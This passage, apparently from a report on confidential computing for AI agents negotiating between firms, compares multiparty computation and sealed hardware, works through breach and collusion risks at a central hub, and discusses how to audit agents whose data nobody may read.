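Running a language model this way takes far more time and bandwidth. According to *From Models to Services* (2026), a system called PUMA needed about five minutes per token (a word or part of one) for a model with 7 billion parameters, so a 500-token negotiation would take almost 42 hours. *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (2026) projects that a 70-billion-parameter model would require sending 18 to 58 gigabytes per token, which would take 24 to 77 minutes over a connection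 of 100 megabits per second. Adding participants slows the process further. In *Federated Inference* (2026), small models took less than a second with two parties and several seconds with five, even without network delays.

Sealed hardware slows a language model by at most about 7%, according to measurements cited by Schlegel and Sun. *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025) proposes using a capable model as the trusted third party where cryptography is impractical. The model would keep nothing between sessions, and rules would control what goes in and out. A and B could use multiparty computation for fixed questions and sealed hardware for questions that require reading. Multiparty computation also requires some trust, because enough colluding participants can defeat many versions of it.

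### What a hub concentrates

For some secrets, a sealed intermediary can take B's place, much as a clearing body takes over a debt through novation. A then depends on the intermediary instead of B to keep the forecast safe. This works only if B never sees the forecast.

A sealed intermediary works only when the recipient needs an answer and not the data itself. It could protect C's route capacity, since A could request a delivery slot without learning how full the lorries are. The forecast is harder to protect, because B could infer much of it from the number of cases it is asked to stock. The intermediary cannot hide customers' addresses from C, whose driver has to know where to go.

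The intermediary also gathers secrets in one place. Suppose each of 12 companies gives a different secret to each of the other 11, which makes 132 secrets. Suppose also that any company or intermediary has a 1% chance each year of being breached, which would expose everything it holds for others.

| | Without a hub | With a hub |
|---|---|---|
| Places that hold other companies' secrets | 12 | 1 |
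| Secrets exposed in one breach | 11 | 132 |
| Chance of at least one breach in a year | 11.4% | 1% |
| Expected number of secrets exposed in a year | 1.32 | 1.32 |

The average loss is the same, but the hub's losses come all at once. The hub lowers the average only if it is harder to break into than its members, even though a thief could take 12 times as much from it. Erasure reduces how much the hub holds at any moment. If each secret spends one minute a day there, at times spread evenly over the day, the hub holds fewer than one secret on average. But an intruder who stayed unnoticed for a day could collect all 132.

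Stephenson and colleagues suggest splitting each secret among several hardware providers, so that no single provider can read it. They estimate how valuable a secret would have to be for three of five providers to gain by colluding. A provider that is caught would lose business worth $7.5 billion. They assume a 0.5% chance of detecting a single breach and about a 4.4% chance of detecting three providers acting together. On these figures, collusion becomes worthwhile when the secret is worth more than roughly $1 billion.

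That figure depends heavily on the assumptions, which the paper calls "somewhat ad hoc". If a conspiracy were no easier to detect than three separate breaches, the same formula would give about $340 million. With only one provider, it gives about $38 million. For a hub, the limit also applies to the combined value of everything the conspirators could take. If the 132 secrets were worth $10 million each, they would total $1.32 billion, so collusion could pay even though each secret is far below the limit.

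### Weaknesses in sealed hardware

Sealed hardware reduces the number of parties that A and B must trust, but some remain. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a guide to one widely used design, lists the chip maker, whoever has physical control of the running machine, and the program inside. Researchers have recently demonstrated practical attacks that require physical access to the machine and special equipment. AMD does not claim that the design stops such attacks, although it has begun to address some of them. So B should not host the machine that holds A's forecast. In a cloud data center, the company that runs the untrusted software usually also has physical control of the machine, so A has to trust that company with the hardware even though A doesn't have to trust its software.

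Attestation has its own weak points. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) warns that a manufacturer working with a spy agency could issue valid attestations for a fake machine. It also describes a past design flaw that let attackers extract secrets and forge attestations using software alone. Manufacturers can often fix such flaws, but a fix does not recover secrets that have already leaked.

Sound hardware will still run an unsafe program if its operator loads one. *What You Trust Is Insecure* (2025) examined 241 open-source projects that use sealed hardware and found insecure coding practices in 25.3% of them, including secrets written into logs. An attestation for one of these programs would still be valid, because it identifies the program without showing that it is safe. Someone has to read the code before A and B rely on it, and each may want its own expert to do so.

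Sealed hardware can still be useful. For a short-lived secret like the forecast, it is probably much safer than sending B a file. Even a small chance of a breach matters more when the secret is long-lived, like a genetic test result.

### Inspecting what nobody may read

A clearing body that checks transactions may want information that sealed hardware hides. In *Trust at Machine Speed*, Chiu imagines two agents arranging an order for 500 units of a laboratory chemical at $12 each. The seller's agent matches the order to a catalog entry of slightly different purity. Both agents' logs show agreement at every step, and nobody notices the error until the wrong chemical arrives. A monitor could catch the mismatch by comparing what each agent thinks it has agreed to, but the companies may not want a third party to read their strategies and private data. Chiu calls this an open problem.

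Running the check inside the enclosure solves part of the problem. A small program could compare the two catalog numbers and release only "match" or "mismatch", and the clearing body could confirm from an attestation that the check ran. But this finds only problems that somebody anticipated. Secrecy can also protect wrongdoing. Two rival shops could use sealed hardware to fix their prices, and a competition authority would later find no messages.

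Erasure also removes evidence that honest parties might need. If B's agent lied during a negotiation that ended without a deal, A would have no transcript to prove it. The hardware could keep an encrypted transcript that opens only with keys from A, B and an arbiter. But A would again be exposed for as long as the transcript existed, because it would contain the forecast.

It would be safer for the hardware to store only a hash of each party's input combined with a long random number. The random number prevents anyone from guessing the input from the hash. A would keep its own input and random number so that it could later prove to an arbiter what it had submitted. If B did the same, the arbiter could settle a dispute over the price comparison by repeating the calculation. These records would not be enough for a negotiation between language models, because the same inputs can produce a different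 conversation the second time.
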